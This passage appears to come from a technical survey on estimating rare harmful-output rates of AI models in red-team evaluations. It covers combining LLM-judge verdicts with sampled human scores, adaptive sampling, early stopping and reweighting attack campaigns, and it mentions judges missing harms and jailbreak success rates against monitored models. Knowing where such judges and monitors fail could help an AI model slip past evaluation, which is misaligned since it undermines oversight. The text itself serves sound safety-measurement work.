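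If the evaluator scores a fixed number of responses from each stratum, and every response in a stratum has the same prediction, m cancels out of the estimate. The estimate is then the average of the strata's mean human scores, weighted by stratum size. Using the judge's raw verdicts as predictions therefore doesn't make the estimate worse, and the evaluator doesn't need an earlier batch of human scores to calibrate them.

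The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviation of the judge's errors in advance and has to use a substitute. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, an open-source library of sampling designs and estimators. Its version of Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation of the judge's own labels in each stratum. This assigns more human scores to strata where the judge's verdicts are mixed, which is sensible if its errors are concentrated there. But if the strata are languages and the judge flags nothing in one of them, the standard deviation there is zero and that language gets no human scores, even though the judge may have missed harmful responses because it handles the language poorly. The evaluator should set a minimum number of human scores for each stratum by hand.

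### Why every response needs a minimum probability

Studies that check only flagged responses leave out the harmful responses that the judge missed, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect this omission. In the running example, people might score all 288 flagged responses and no others. If the evaluator then assumed that the rest were harmless, the estimate for these 10,000 responses would be 0.90%, with a 95% interval of zero width.

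A tiny positive probability keeps the estimate unbiased but can make it very unstable. Suppose the judge is so confident about one of the ten missed harms that the evaluator gives it a scoring probability of 1 in 1,000. This response adds 999 to S and raises the true standard error in the best design from 0.21 to 0.37 percentage points. It would add ten percentage points to the estimate in one study out of 1,000 and go unread in the rest, where the reported standard error would leave out this extra uncertainty.

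The formal results reflect this danger. GLIDE's active sampler requires every uncertainty score to be above zero. The theorem that justifies the confidence interval in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every scoring probability stays above a fixed positive minimum.

Zrnic and Candès's remedy is to mix the uncertainty-based rule with uniform sampling:

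π = (1 − τ) × (uncertainty-based probability) + τ × h/n.

They tune τ on historical data if they have any, and use 0.5 by default in studies that update the predictions during the study. With τ = 0.5 in the running example, no response has a probability below 1/40, so no human score gets a weight above 40. The standard error rises from 0.21 to 0.22 points, a small increase in return for protection against errors the judge makes with high confidence.

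### When the judge's confidence is unreliable

Language models are often overconfident, so it is risky to use a judge's stated confidence to set each response's probability of being scored by a human. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to decide how far to move from uncertainty-based sampling towards uniform sampling. They first use a fully labelled "burn-in" sample to estimate how the size of the prediction error varies. For each of a range of sampling rules, from purely uncertainty-based to uniform, they then calculate the largest variance that could result if these error estimates were wrong by a limited amount. They pick the rule for which this variance is smallest.

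Tests of the robust sampling method used a survey of American adults, census data and three collections of text, with 500 trials for each setting. For the text, the tests estimated quantities such as the share of news headlines containing misinformation, and GPT-4o supplied the labels and its confidence in them. Sampling in proportion to the model's stated uncertainty often gave wide intervals. The robust method was essentially never worse than either uniform or uncertainty-based sampling, and sometimes much better than both. When the burn-in sample was small, the robust method stayed close to uniform sampling.

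The guarantee of doing no worse than uniform sampling holds only in large samples and requires good estimates of the judge's errors. These are hard to get when harms are rare. In the running example, a burn-in sample of 200 unflagged responses would contain no missed harm about 81% of the time, and the judge would then appear never to miss any. A fixed minimum probability of human scoring is safer because it doesn't depend on having already seen the judge miss a harm.

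Even if an uncertainty score ranks items correctly, π may need to rise more slowly or more quickly than the score, as the comparison between 2 × min(p, 1 − p) and the square root showed. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this by fitting a smooth curve from uncertainty to scoring probability, choosing the curve with the lowest estimated variance within the budget. OPAL was tested on chest X-rays, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below the age of 40. With 10% to 20% of the images labelled, and 500 repetitions at each budget, the effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels. OPAL also has to estimate the errors from labelled data, so rare failures are a problem for it too.

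### The factor-two limit

With uniform sampling and calibrated predictions, 500 human scores in the running example are worth 676. This modest gain is typical. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and people score a uniform random sample, no unbiased estimator that treats the judge as a black box can multiply the value of the human scores by more than

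1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the verdict and the human score. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² is the same as Kim's R², which is 0.27 in the example, so the limit is 1.38.

Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with people on at least half of the responses, but its agreement rate is no higher than the tested model's own score. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can make the human scores worth at most twice as many.

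Dorner and colleagues explicitly include safety tests, where the model's score is the share of its responses that are safe. If a model is 99% safe, the cap applies unless the judge agrees with people on more than 99% of responses. The judge in the running example agrees on 97.9%. Even a judge that caught 95% of harmful responses and cleared 99% of harmless ones would fall just short. In 10,000 responses, it would miss 5 harmful ones and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones, so it would agree with people on 98.96%.

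The condition means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful responses. Its mistakes are the missed harms plus the false alarms, and the harmful responses are the missed harms plus the caught harms. Subtracting the missed harms from both totals leaves at least as many false alarms as caught harms, so at most half of the judge's flags are correct. For any judge that does better than chance, ρ² is at most the share of flags that are correct times the share of harmful responses caught. The first share is at most one half and the second is at most one, so ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

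An evaluator can therefore check whether the cap applies by having people score a random sample of flagged responses. The cap applies if half or more are false alarms. Dorner and colleagues also cover judges that make fewer mistakes than the tested model. If a judge makes only a fraction ε as many, the cap rises to 2/ε. For a model that is 99% safe, even a cap of 4 requires a judge that is wrong on no more than 0.5% of responses.

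The paper presents the theorem as a warning about using older models to judge newer, more capable ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the limit stayed below two with yes-or-no verdicts, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The paper suggests that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than the task itself. Recognising bomb-making instructions is easier than resisting every attempt to extract them, but that isn't enough when harm is rare. The judge also has to make fewer mistakes than the model has failures, and a model that is 99% safe fails only 1% of the time.

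### Why choosing the responses can beat the cap

The theorem assumes that people score a uniform random sample, as the paper points out. It limits how much the judge's predictions can help after that sample is drawn, but not how much the judge can help by improving the choice of sample. In the running example, setting π proportional to e makes 500 human scores worth 2,340, a factor of 4.7. The limit for the same judge under uniform sampling is a factor of 1.38.

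Dorner and colleagues also ran experiments with strata and found that adding the judge's predictions rarely improved on stratified human scoring by more than a factor of two. Both methods in that comparison used stratification, so it provides little evidence of how much an evaluator gains by using the judge to form the strata and allocate human scoring among them.

The gain depends heavily on how many harmful responses the judge misses. Suppose the judge caught 50 of the 100 harmful responses instead of 90, with the same 198 false alarms. The best allocation of 500 human scores would then have a standard error of 0.36 points and match the precision of about 780 plain scores, a factor of 1.6. The 50 missed responses would be scattered among 9,752 unflagged ones, and the judge's output would not help people find them. For this purpose, a judge that misses fewer harmful responses is generally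 better, even if it raises more false alarms.

### Setting the budget in money

The designs so far take the number of responses as given. If an evaluator can generate more, the number of responses becomes part of the decision. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the cheapest combination. Let r be the cost of a judge's verdict divided by the cost of a human score, V the variance of the human scores, and E the average squared error of the predictions. If all responses have the same scoring probability, the best value is

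π = √(r × E/(V − E)),

provided that E is less than V/(1 + r). Otherwise people should score every response, and the judge's predictions play no part in the estimate.

With raw verdicts in the running example, E is 0.0208 and V is 0.0099, so the rule is to stop using the judge. Calibrated predictions lower E to 0.0072. If a human score costs 100 times as much as a verdict, the best π is then 0.16, or about six judged responses per human score, and the total cost is 18% lower than with human scores alone at the same precision. If π can vary with the verdict, the best probabilities are 0.89 for flagged responses and 0.06 for unflagged ones, and the cost falls by 75%. These figures assume that the evaluator knows the judge's error rates in advance, so a real study would save less.

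Brawand and colleagues extend the approach to several judges with different prices. Their method determines which judges to run on each item and then whether to pay for a human label. In their experiments on synthetic, medical, income and marketing data, the gains over a single predictor varied with the budget and with the predictors' prices and errors.

### What the experiments found

The largest reported savings come from outside AI evaluation. Zrnic and Candès used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. They trained a model on half of the data to predict each person's answer from age, education, party and other background information, then simulated 1,000 studies on the other half. Uncertainty-based sampling needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain survey for Biden and over 70% fewer for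 Trump. Most of this saving came from the predictions, since uncertainty-based sampling needed about 25% fewer answers than uniform sampling with the same predictions.

The choice of items mattered more in their census experiment, which estimated how income varies with age. Uncertainty-based sampling needed around 80% fewer labels than a plain sample and over 60% fewer than uniform sampling with predictions. But it did worse than uniform sampling when they trained the survey model on only ten people and never updated it. Coverage was close to the 90% target in the main experiments, but none of them estimated a rate as low as those in most safety tests.

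Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their cost rule on chatbot comparisons by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. With settings learned from comparisons between other models, varying π reached a typical error of five percentage points at about 40% of the baseline cost. However, the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini verdicts, so this experiment shows a small model reducing the need for a larger one. Another experiment used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source document. There, varying π was only slightly better than the best fixed probability. The judge's uncertainty scores hardly differed between answers and poorly predicted its errors.

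Merad and colleagues ran the closest experiment to red-teaming, using R-Judge, a public benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants in five domains, including finance and programming. Experts had labelled whether the assistant's behaviour was risky in each conversation. They labelled 52.5% as risky, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, flagged 65.5%. Merad and colleagues hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the risk rate, and repeated this 1,000 times for each method.

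At the 90% level, combining the judge with the expert labels made intervals 16% to 20% narrower than using the labels alone, so 100 labels gave the precision of 143 to 157 labels used alone. Coverage stayed close to its target. Stratifying by domain did slightly better than the other methods, and sampling by the judge's stated confidence was no better than stratifying. The correlation between judge and experts was 0.59, which limits the gain in the effective number of labels under uniform sampling to a factor of 1.53. Saving about a third of the expert labels is useful, but the best design in the running example saves much more. Half of the conversations contained risky behaviour, so the uncertainty was not concentrated in a small group of flagged responses. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how uncertainty-based sampling performs when harm is rare.

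*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) compares seven ways of choosing items for human labelling and reports up to 41% better precision than random selection. That precision is for estimates of agreement between the judge and people, and a sample that is efficient for this purpose may be a poor one for estimating a harm rate.

### Evidence from online platforms

Social media companies have faced the same problem with posts for years. Facebook (2019), in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, defines prevalence as the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, and estimates it by labelling a sample of viewed content. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate. Google asked an expert to review the sampling behind it, and Analysis Group published the review.

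Pinterest's system is the closest to the designs above. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, it draws a new sample every day and gives each item a weight of

views × (risk scoreᵞ + ε).

The risk score comes from a safety classifier. The small constant ε keeps every item's probability above zero, even when the classifier scores it very low. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky content. If the score were a calibrated probability of rare harm, the square-root rule would correspond to γ = 0.5. Pinterest uses γ = 1, and in its simulations results deteriorated sharply above 2. Because the estimate uses inverse probability weights, a worse classifier only widens the interval.

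Pinterest's method uses inverse probability weighting without the predictions that AIPW adds. A language model now labels the sample instead of people, which Pinterest says cut costs more than tenfold. The company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human labels before launching a metric, and keeps monitoring them afterwards. But it normally publishes the model-based figure without correction. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that false positives can inflate the figure when violations are rare, and they recommend correcting it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

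Pinterest's experience shows that classifier-weighted sampling can run daily at a very large scale, but not how much human work it saves at a given accuracy, because a model produces the labels and the company keeps its prevalence figures confidential. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) calibrates a score once and reuses it, so each experiment needs no new labels. This works only if the relationship between the score and the label stays the same.

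No published study appears to have used AIPW to estimate a harmful-output rate from a real adaptive red-team campaign. Even careful campaigns report plain success rates. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers repeatedly refined their attacks on several versions of a model. The success rate was 36.2% against GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against a retrained version, and 7.1% when an output monitor was added. Wan and colleagues selected eight evaluators to reflect common practice in red-teaming: a refusal-phrase matcher, three classifiers and four language-model judge prompts. None of them includes a correction from human scores. The savings calculated here for rare harms therefore rest on the variance formula and on experiments in other fields.

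## Does the interval hold when earlier scores decide what is scored next?

The designs so far set every scoring probability before people score any outputs, but most evaluators would rather adjust the probabilities as scores come in. AIPW stays unbiased under these adjustments as long as the evaluator sets each output's probability before seeing its human score. Even then, the 95% interval can miss the true rate too often, and stopping the study early can bias the estimate as well as make the interval unreliable.

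### Why the estimate stays unbiased

Suppose the evaluator takes the responses one at a time. Before deciding whether to send response t to a person, the evaluator computes its prediction mₜ and its scoring probability πₜ from the response itself and from all earlier human scores. A random number then decides whether a person scores it. The response contributes

mₜ + (Rₜ/πₜ)(Yₜ − mₜ).

Given the past, mₜ and πₜ are fixed numbers, so the earlier proof applies to this response on its own, and the response's contribution equals Yₜ on average. This holds for every possible past, so the average of all n contributions is also unbiased.

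The error in each contribution, (Rₜ/πₜ − 1)(Yₜ − mₜ), has a mean of zero whatever happened before, so the errors form a martingale difference sequence. Early errors may affect the size of later ones by changing the scoring probabilities, but not their mean. Any two errors are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as it would be if they were independent.

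Cross-fitting is also unnecessary, because the evaluator makes each prediction before seeing the score that corrects it. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, rely on this to refit their predictions as human scores arrive, without splitting the sample.

An evaluator can easily make the mistake of refitting the predictions with a response's own score before computing that response's contribution. This uses the score twice, once to fit the prediction and once to correct it. Going back to skipped responses causes a different error if the weights ignore the second pass. A response with a 1 in 40 chance of being scored on each of two passes has about a 1 in 20 chance overall, so a weight of 40 would be about twice what it should be.

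### What goes wrong when the evaluator favours one category

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem with a simulated trial of two treatments, or "arms". The trial splits the first half of its subjects evenly between the arms, then gives each remaining subject a 90% chance of being assigned the arm that looks better.

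Attack categories can take the place of the arms. Suppose that role-play prompts and prompts in rare languages both produce harmful responses 10% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know this runs 400 prompts and has a person score every response. Each of the first 200 prompts is equally likely to come from either category. Each of the other 200 has a 90% chance of coming from the category that looked more harmful in the first 200.

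The plain average of the role-play scores comes out at about 9.6% instead of 10%, because later prompts dilute an early overestimate much more than an early underestimate. If role-play looked more harmful by chance, it gets about 180 more prompts, and the early scores make up 36% of its final average. If it looked less harmful, it gets only about 20 more, and the early scores make up 83%.

AIPW removes this bias because it divides by the fixed number of prompts, which gives each half of the study the same weight on either path. The probability of choosing the category replaces π. But the precision now depends on chance, because a role-play score in the second half has a weight of 1.1 if role-play came out ahead and 10 if it fell behind. The table gives large-sample approximations with m set to 0.1. It also includes a reweighted version of AIPW, explained in the next part.

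| Estimate of the role-play rate | Weight on first half (ahead / behind) | Average error in points (ahead / behind) | Overall bias in points | Standard error in points (ahead / behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36% / 83% | +0.6 / −1.4 | −0.4 | 1.8 / 2.7 |
| AIPW | 50% / 50% | +0.8 / −0.8 | 0 | 1.9 / 3.7 |
| Reweighted AIPW | 43% / 69% | +0.7 / −1.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 / 2.9 |

Over many studies, the AIPW estimates form a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, but the usual interval assumes a single bell curve. In this example, an interval based on the standard error of the path actually taken still covers the truth about 95% of the time, although it lies above the truth in about 3% of studies and below it in 2%. This coverage depends on the symmetry between two equally harmful categories, so an evaluator can't count on it elsewhere. When Hadad and colleagues simulated three equally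 good arms and updated the probabilities throughout the experiment, the AIPW results were far from normally distributed.

Bibaut and Kallus (2024) explain in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* that an estimate follows a normal curve only if no single contribution dominates the sum and the total variance ends up close to a value predictable at the start. If a study first tries both arms and then commits to favouring one, the total variance of the inverse-weighted estimate has two possible values, depending on which arm it favours, however long the study runs. The plain average of an arm's scores does better in that design, because dividing by the arm's own sample size adjusts for which arm was favoured. But the plain average also stops being normal when the trial period takes up half the study, as it does here.

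Adaptive scoring affects the interval for the whole prompt pool less than the intervals for single categories. If each category makes up half of the pool, the AIPW estimate of the overall rate has the same standard error whichever category comes out ahead, because one always has a selection probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The normal interval therefore works in that case. Favouring the category that looks worst helps find failures, but it makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise, with a standard error of 2.1 points compared with 1.5 under an even split.

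### Reweighting the steps

To repair the interval, Hadad and colleagues give each step a weight hₜ, which the analyst sets before seeing that step's outcome. If Γₜ is the AIPW contribution at step t, the adaptively weighted estimate is

Σ hₜΓₜ / Σ hₜ.

The variance of Γₜ is roughly proportional to 1/πₜ. Setting hₜ to √πₜ makes hₜ²/πₜ always equal 1, so every weighted contribution has roughly the same variance. The variance of the numerator then no longer depends on the path, and the denominator only rescales the numerator.

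If role-play falls behind in the example, its later steps get a weight of 0.32, compared with 0.71 for the earlier ones. Its standard error drops from 3.7 to 2.9 points. The estimate becomes slightly biased because the denominator depends on the path. The interval still holds because it depends on the error divided by the standard error. That ratio averages +0.4 on one path and −0.4 on the other, and over both paths it follows a normal curve.

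The theorem behind this method places three conditions on the weights:

- The effective number of scores has to grow without limit.
- The total of hₜ²/πₜ has to come out close to its expected value, whichever path the selection takes.
- A handful of steps must not dominate the total.

The predictions also have to settle down, and either they settle on the true rate or the selection probabilities settle as well.

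Hadad and colleagues tested two weighting schemes in simulations with up to 100,000 observations. Intervals from both schemes had roughly correct coverage, even when the worst arm received only about 50 observations. Ordinary intervals around the plain average covered the true value far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly equal.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, extend square-root weights to regression models. An evaluator could use their method to estimate how harm depends on language and attack type, provided the regression model is correct. They also require the interval to be uniformly valid, meaning that a single sample size must be large enough to give accurate coverage for every possible set of true rates. Without this, coverage could approach the correct level for any given pair of categories as the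 sample grows, but still be too low for some pair at every sample size. The main danger is categories with nearly equal rates, because which one is selected more often then depends on chance.

Reweighting can't help with a category that the rule has stopped sampling. Sampling probabilities may shrink during the study, but only more slowly than 1/t. The analyst also has to know them, which rules out procedures that always pick the worst-looking category. Every step has to estimate the same rate. If a developer patches the model halfway through, or the evaluator works through a list sorted by language, giving some steps less weight changes what the estimate refers to.

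### When the ordinary interval is good enough

An evaluator can usually skip the reweighting if every response has a reasonable minimum probability of being scored and the selection rule soon reaches much the same probabilities in every run of the study. The total variance is then predictable, and the study behaves almost as if it had used those probabilities from the start. Hadad and colleagues point out that the minimum isn't enough by itself, because a rule can stay above it and still end up concentrating on a different category in each run.

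Rules that learn where the judge makes mistakes tend to settle, since the error rates are fixed and more scores pin them down. In the running example, 500 human scores for 10,000 responses give a standard error of 0.21 percentage points with the best probabilities. Early results could lead an evaluator astray in either direction:

- After seeing no missed harm, the evaluator might cut unflagged responses to a minimum probability of 1/40 and have people read most of the flagged ones. The standard error would be 0.22.
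- After finding one missed harm in the first 50 unflagged responses, the evaluator might conclude that 2% of them are harmful and move many readings there. The standard error would be 0.25.

Using earlier scores to choose what is scored next makes little difference to whether this interval holds. The small number of harmful outputs that the judge missed is a much bigger problem.

A cautious evaluator can also update the rule just once, after a pilot, and base the interval on only the later scores. Conditional on the pilot, those scores come from an ordinary fixed design. Setting aside 50 of 500 scores for the pilot makes the interval about 5% wider.

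### Stopping early

Evaluators often want to watch the interval as scores arrive and stop once it is narrow enough or clearly below a safety threshold. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that an ordinary interval has the stated coverage only if the number of scores is fixed in advance. Each look at the interval is another chance for it to exclude the true rate. With five equally spaced looks and a normally distributed estimate, the chance that at least one of the 95% intervals excludes the true rate is about 14%, and with ten looks it is about 19%.

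Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is also risky when harm is rare. In the earlier example with 386 human scores, the reported standard error was much too small when people happened to find no harm that the judge had missed. An evaluator who stops at a target width will therefore tend to stop when people haven't yet found any such harm, and the estimate is then too low.

Early stopping can bias the estimate even with the simplest sampling. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and the evaluator scores one response, stops if it is harmful, and otherwise scores one more. The estimate is then 100% in 10% of cases, 50% in 9%, and 0% in the rest, so it averages 14.5%. The martingale argument doesn't apply because the number of scores in the denominator depends on the results.

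A confidence sequence allows the evaluator to look at any time and stop for any reason. It is a series of intervals, one after each step, and the probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least 95%. The usual construction imagines a gambler betting against each candidate rate:

1. For a candidate rate of 2%, the gambler starts with $1. Before each response, the gambler chooses a stake λ, positive to bet that the rate is higher than 2% and negative to bet that it is lower.
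2. The response's AIPW contribution Γ then multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Γ − 0.02).
3. If the true rate is 2%, every bet is fair, and no strategy makes money on average. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20.
4. The evaluator rules out each candidate rate against which the gambler has reached $20. The remaining rates form the interval.

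This interval is valid if each contribution to the estimate has the correct mean given the earlier data. That condition holds when the prompts are drawn at random from the pool and the evaluator sets each prompt's selection probability and predicted score before seeing its human score. The interval doesn't require the estimate to be approximately normal or the selection rule to converge.

The betting method needs more responses when scoring probabilities can be small. The gambler must never go into debt, so the stake has to be small enough to survive the largest possible contribution, about 1/π. Suppose the minimum π is 1/40, all predictions are zero and people find no harm. Each response then multiplies the money bet against 2% by at most 1 + 0.02/40, or 1.0005, so the gambler needs about 6,000 responses to reach $20. If even a few responses could have a scoring probability of 1 in 1,000,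 the stake would have to be 25 times smaller throughout, and reaching $20 would take about 150,000 responses. Hsu and Shekhar saw this effect in simulations with 500 questions. With the betting method, a selection rule designed to speed up the gambler's winnings did much worse than uniform selection, even though it used the true probability of success on every question.

Gao and colleagues simulated a stream of 10,000 items with a true rate of 50% and about 2,000 human scores. Their confidence sequence, which allows stopping at any time, ended up 0.054 wide, while their interval for a fixed end point was 0.034 wide. A plain average of 2,000 randomly chosen human scores would have an interval about 0.044 wide, so in this case allowing for stopping at any time widened the interval more than the judges' predictions narrowed it.

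That freedom is worth a wider interval when the answer may be obvious early. If people score every response and the evaluator only needs to know whether the rate is below 10%, about 30 harmless responses in a row are enough. If a study needs only a few looks, the evaluator can widen the intervals less by scheduling five looks in advance and using a 99% interval at each. The chance that any of the five misses the true rate is then at most 5%, provided each interval is accurate on its own. These intervals are only about 31% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

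### Does adaptive selection pay?

Several methods from 2026 combine adaptive selection with valid intervals. Some go through the items once, deciding in turn whether to have each one scored. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) reanalyses a design of this type from Zrnic and Candès. Other methods can return to any unscored item. These include *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) and *CELEUS* (2026), which measures a language model's error rate on a benchmark.

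| Study | How it selects items | Allows early stopping | Compared with uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sfyraki and Wang | One pass, in order | Not in the main experiments | About the same width when both update their predictions |
| Wu and colleagues | Any unscored item in the pool | No | Better on 4 of 7 datasets when both use predictions |
| Gao and colleagues | One pass, in order | Yes | About 10% fewer human scores in a simulation |
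| *CELEUS* | Any unscored item in the pool | Yes | 18% to 37% fewer labels than uniform selection without predictions |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Any question on a fixed list | Yes | No consistent winner |

*CELEUS* uses the same formula at each step as Wu and colleagues. For a pool of N responses, both methods add the existing scores to the predictions for the unscored responses and divide by N. They then draw one unscored response with known probability q and add (Y − m)/(Nq) to correct the predictions, where Y is the response's score and m is its prediction. The estimate is unbiased at every step, so an evaluator can return to skipped responses without distorting the weights. Wu and colleagues average these estimates and use a normal interval, while *CELEUS* uses them for betting.

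Wu and colleagues prove that drawing from the whole pool is more precise than a single pass when the prediction errors tend to fall in one direction. Their proof assumes an idealised rule based on the true size of every error. In red-teaming, the raw verdicts of a judge that raises many false alarms and misses few harms have errors of this kind. Calibrating the predictions removes most of this imbalance, so the advantage should be smaller.

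The evidence that adaptive selection beats uniform selection is weaker. Sfyraki and Wang compared an uncertainty-based rule with one that quickly converged to the same scoring probability for every item. The rules gave intervals of similar width on three real datasets and one synthetic one. Both did better than uniform selection with fixed predictions, so most of the benefit in these tests seems to have come from updating the predictions. Sfyraki and Wang also show that a rule that doesn't depend on the current item should simply use the highest probability the budget allows. This result doesn't apply to a rule that uses the judge's verdict on the current response, and the large saving in the running example comes from using that verdict.

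Gao and colleagues give a formula for the ideal gain, which depends on how much the uncertainty about the human score varies between items. In their simulation, this variation was modest, and so was the gain. In the running example, the uncertainty is concentrated in the flagged responses, so the gain is much larger. Gao and colleagues also tested simpler rules. Selecting items on which the judges were unsure did about as well as uniform selection, and selecting items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse.

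Updating the predictions can also hurt performance. Wu and colleagues' method did worse than uniform selection with predictions on three datasets (malware, HIV drug screening and a survey about online scams), where a single update made the predictions worse on average. When they kept the initial predictions fixed, the method did better than uniform selection on all three. An evaluator who recalibrates a judge after every human score should therefore check that the predictions are improving.

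*CELEUS* reports the largest savings, needing 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method to reach an interval 0.05 wide. But a version with uniform selection and no predictions achieved between 62% and 82% of that saving. The comparison also omits a plain random sample of fixed size, which needs at most about 1,540 labels for a 95% interval of that width, while *CELEUS* needed between 3,156 and 5,840. The main real-data result from Gao and colleagues omits the same comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, 21% fewer than the best competitor, but a plain sample of fixed size would need at most 385. A fixed sample size is therefore the better choice for evaluators who can commit to one in advance.

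*CELEUS* also widens the interval when evaluators want the rate for the distribution the pool was drawn from, not just for the pool itself. It does this using a worst-case bound that depends on the pool's size. For 10,000 responses, this adds about 1.5 percentage points on each side, which is more than the entire harmful-output rate in the running example.

Most of the methods had good coverage in their own tests, but those tests mainly involved common outcomes. The *CELEUS* interval missed the true value in about 2% of simulated runs. The interval from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that also stops at a target width, missed it in 16%. The *CELEUS* paper attributes this to Cer-Eval using the same data to group the items and to compute the interval.

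Wu and colleagues report the most worrying result for safety testing. One of their datasets contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223, or about 0.16%, were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, their 95% interval contained the true rate only 64.6% of the time. Coverage was 82.0% and 63.4% for two other adaptive methods, and 92.1% for uniform selection with or without predictions. They suspect that the cause was a group of 39 frauds to which the initial model had given a probability below 1%. The adaptive rules seldom selected these frauds, and a study that found none of them produced an estimate that was too low and an interval that was too narrow. As a safeguard, they had spread half of the selection probability evenly over the pool, but with this budget that half would select only about 0.5 of the 39 frauds on average.

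## What can be estimated when an attacker writes the prompts?

The methods so far choose among prompts and responses that already exist. What an evaluator can estimate from a red-team campaign depends on where its prompts came from:

- Software picks prompts from a fixed pool with logged probabilities. As before, the evaluator can estimate the rate for the pool.
- A generator writes each prompt with a known probability q. The evaluator can estimate the rate for another distribution p, called the reference distribution, by also weighting each response by p/q.
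- A person or an unrestricted attacker model writes whatever seems promising. Nobody knows q, and AIPW can only estimate what share of the campaign's own responses people would call harmful.

### Weighting a campaign to match a reference distribution

Suppose the reference distribution is a specified mix of requests, 1% of which involve role-play. The generator draws half of its prompts from that category because the model fails there most often.

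| Category | Share of campaign (q) | Share of reference (p) | Weight p/q | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 1% | 0.02 | 40% |
| Everything else | 50% | 99% | 1.98 | 0.5% |

The campaign's rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 20.25%. This is about 23 times the rate for the reference distribution, which is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.895%. Applying the weights to the campaign's results gives the reference rate, 0.5 × 0.02 × 40% + 0.5 × 1.98 × 0.5% = 0.895%.

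With a judge and human scores, the evaluator averages

(p/q) × [m + (R/π)(Y − m)]

over the campaign's responses. The part in brackets equals Y on average, and p/q turns an average over the generator's prompts into an average over the reference distribution. The two weights multiply. If people score an unflagged response with probability 1/40, a missed harm outside the role-play category counts 1.98 × 40, or about 79 times. The generator may also change its probabilities during the campaign, provided the evaluator uses the q that applied when it wrote each prompt.

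Concentrating on the worst category helps an evaluator find failures, but it doesn't make this estimate more precise. If people score the responses to all 1,000 campaign prompts, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for 1,000 prompts drawn from the reference distribution. More than half of the reference rate comes from ordinary requests, and the campaign includes only half as many of those as the reference distribution does. A generator that drew about 8% of its prompts from the role-play category would give the lowest standard error, 0.24 points.

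The example assumes that within each category the generator writes the same prompts as the reference distribution, in the same proportions. If it doesn't, p and q have to be probabilities of individual prompts. These can be computed for a system that fills in templates at random, and for a language model, which assigns a probability to every token. But a prompt's weight is the product of the p/q ratios of its tokens, so small differences build up. If each token of a 100-token prompt is 10% more likely under p than under q, the prompt's weight is about 14,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same build-up for long responses. An attacker model that writes private drafts before sending a prompt is harder still to handle, because q is then a sum over all the drafts that could lead to that prompt.

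The reference distribution is often the bigger obstacle. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets had text similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other, but less than 0.06 with the user queries. The low similarity to user queries is unsurprising because those queries represent ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so nobody outside the AI companies can check whether the test sets resemble it.

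Some test sets don't match their own description. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts meant to violate usage policies. Ten were about political activities, and they judged that complying would be a clear violation for one, borderline for seven and not a violation for two. An evaluator can still choose a reference distribution, such as a fixed mix of attack types and languages, but the resulting rate describes only that mix.

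### Prompts the campaign seldom or never writes

The weights work only if the generator has some chance of writing every prompt in the reference distribution that could lead to harm. Statisticians call this condition overlap. Human scoring has a similar requirement, that every response must have some chance of being scored.

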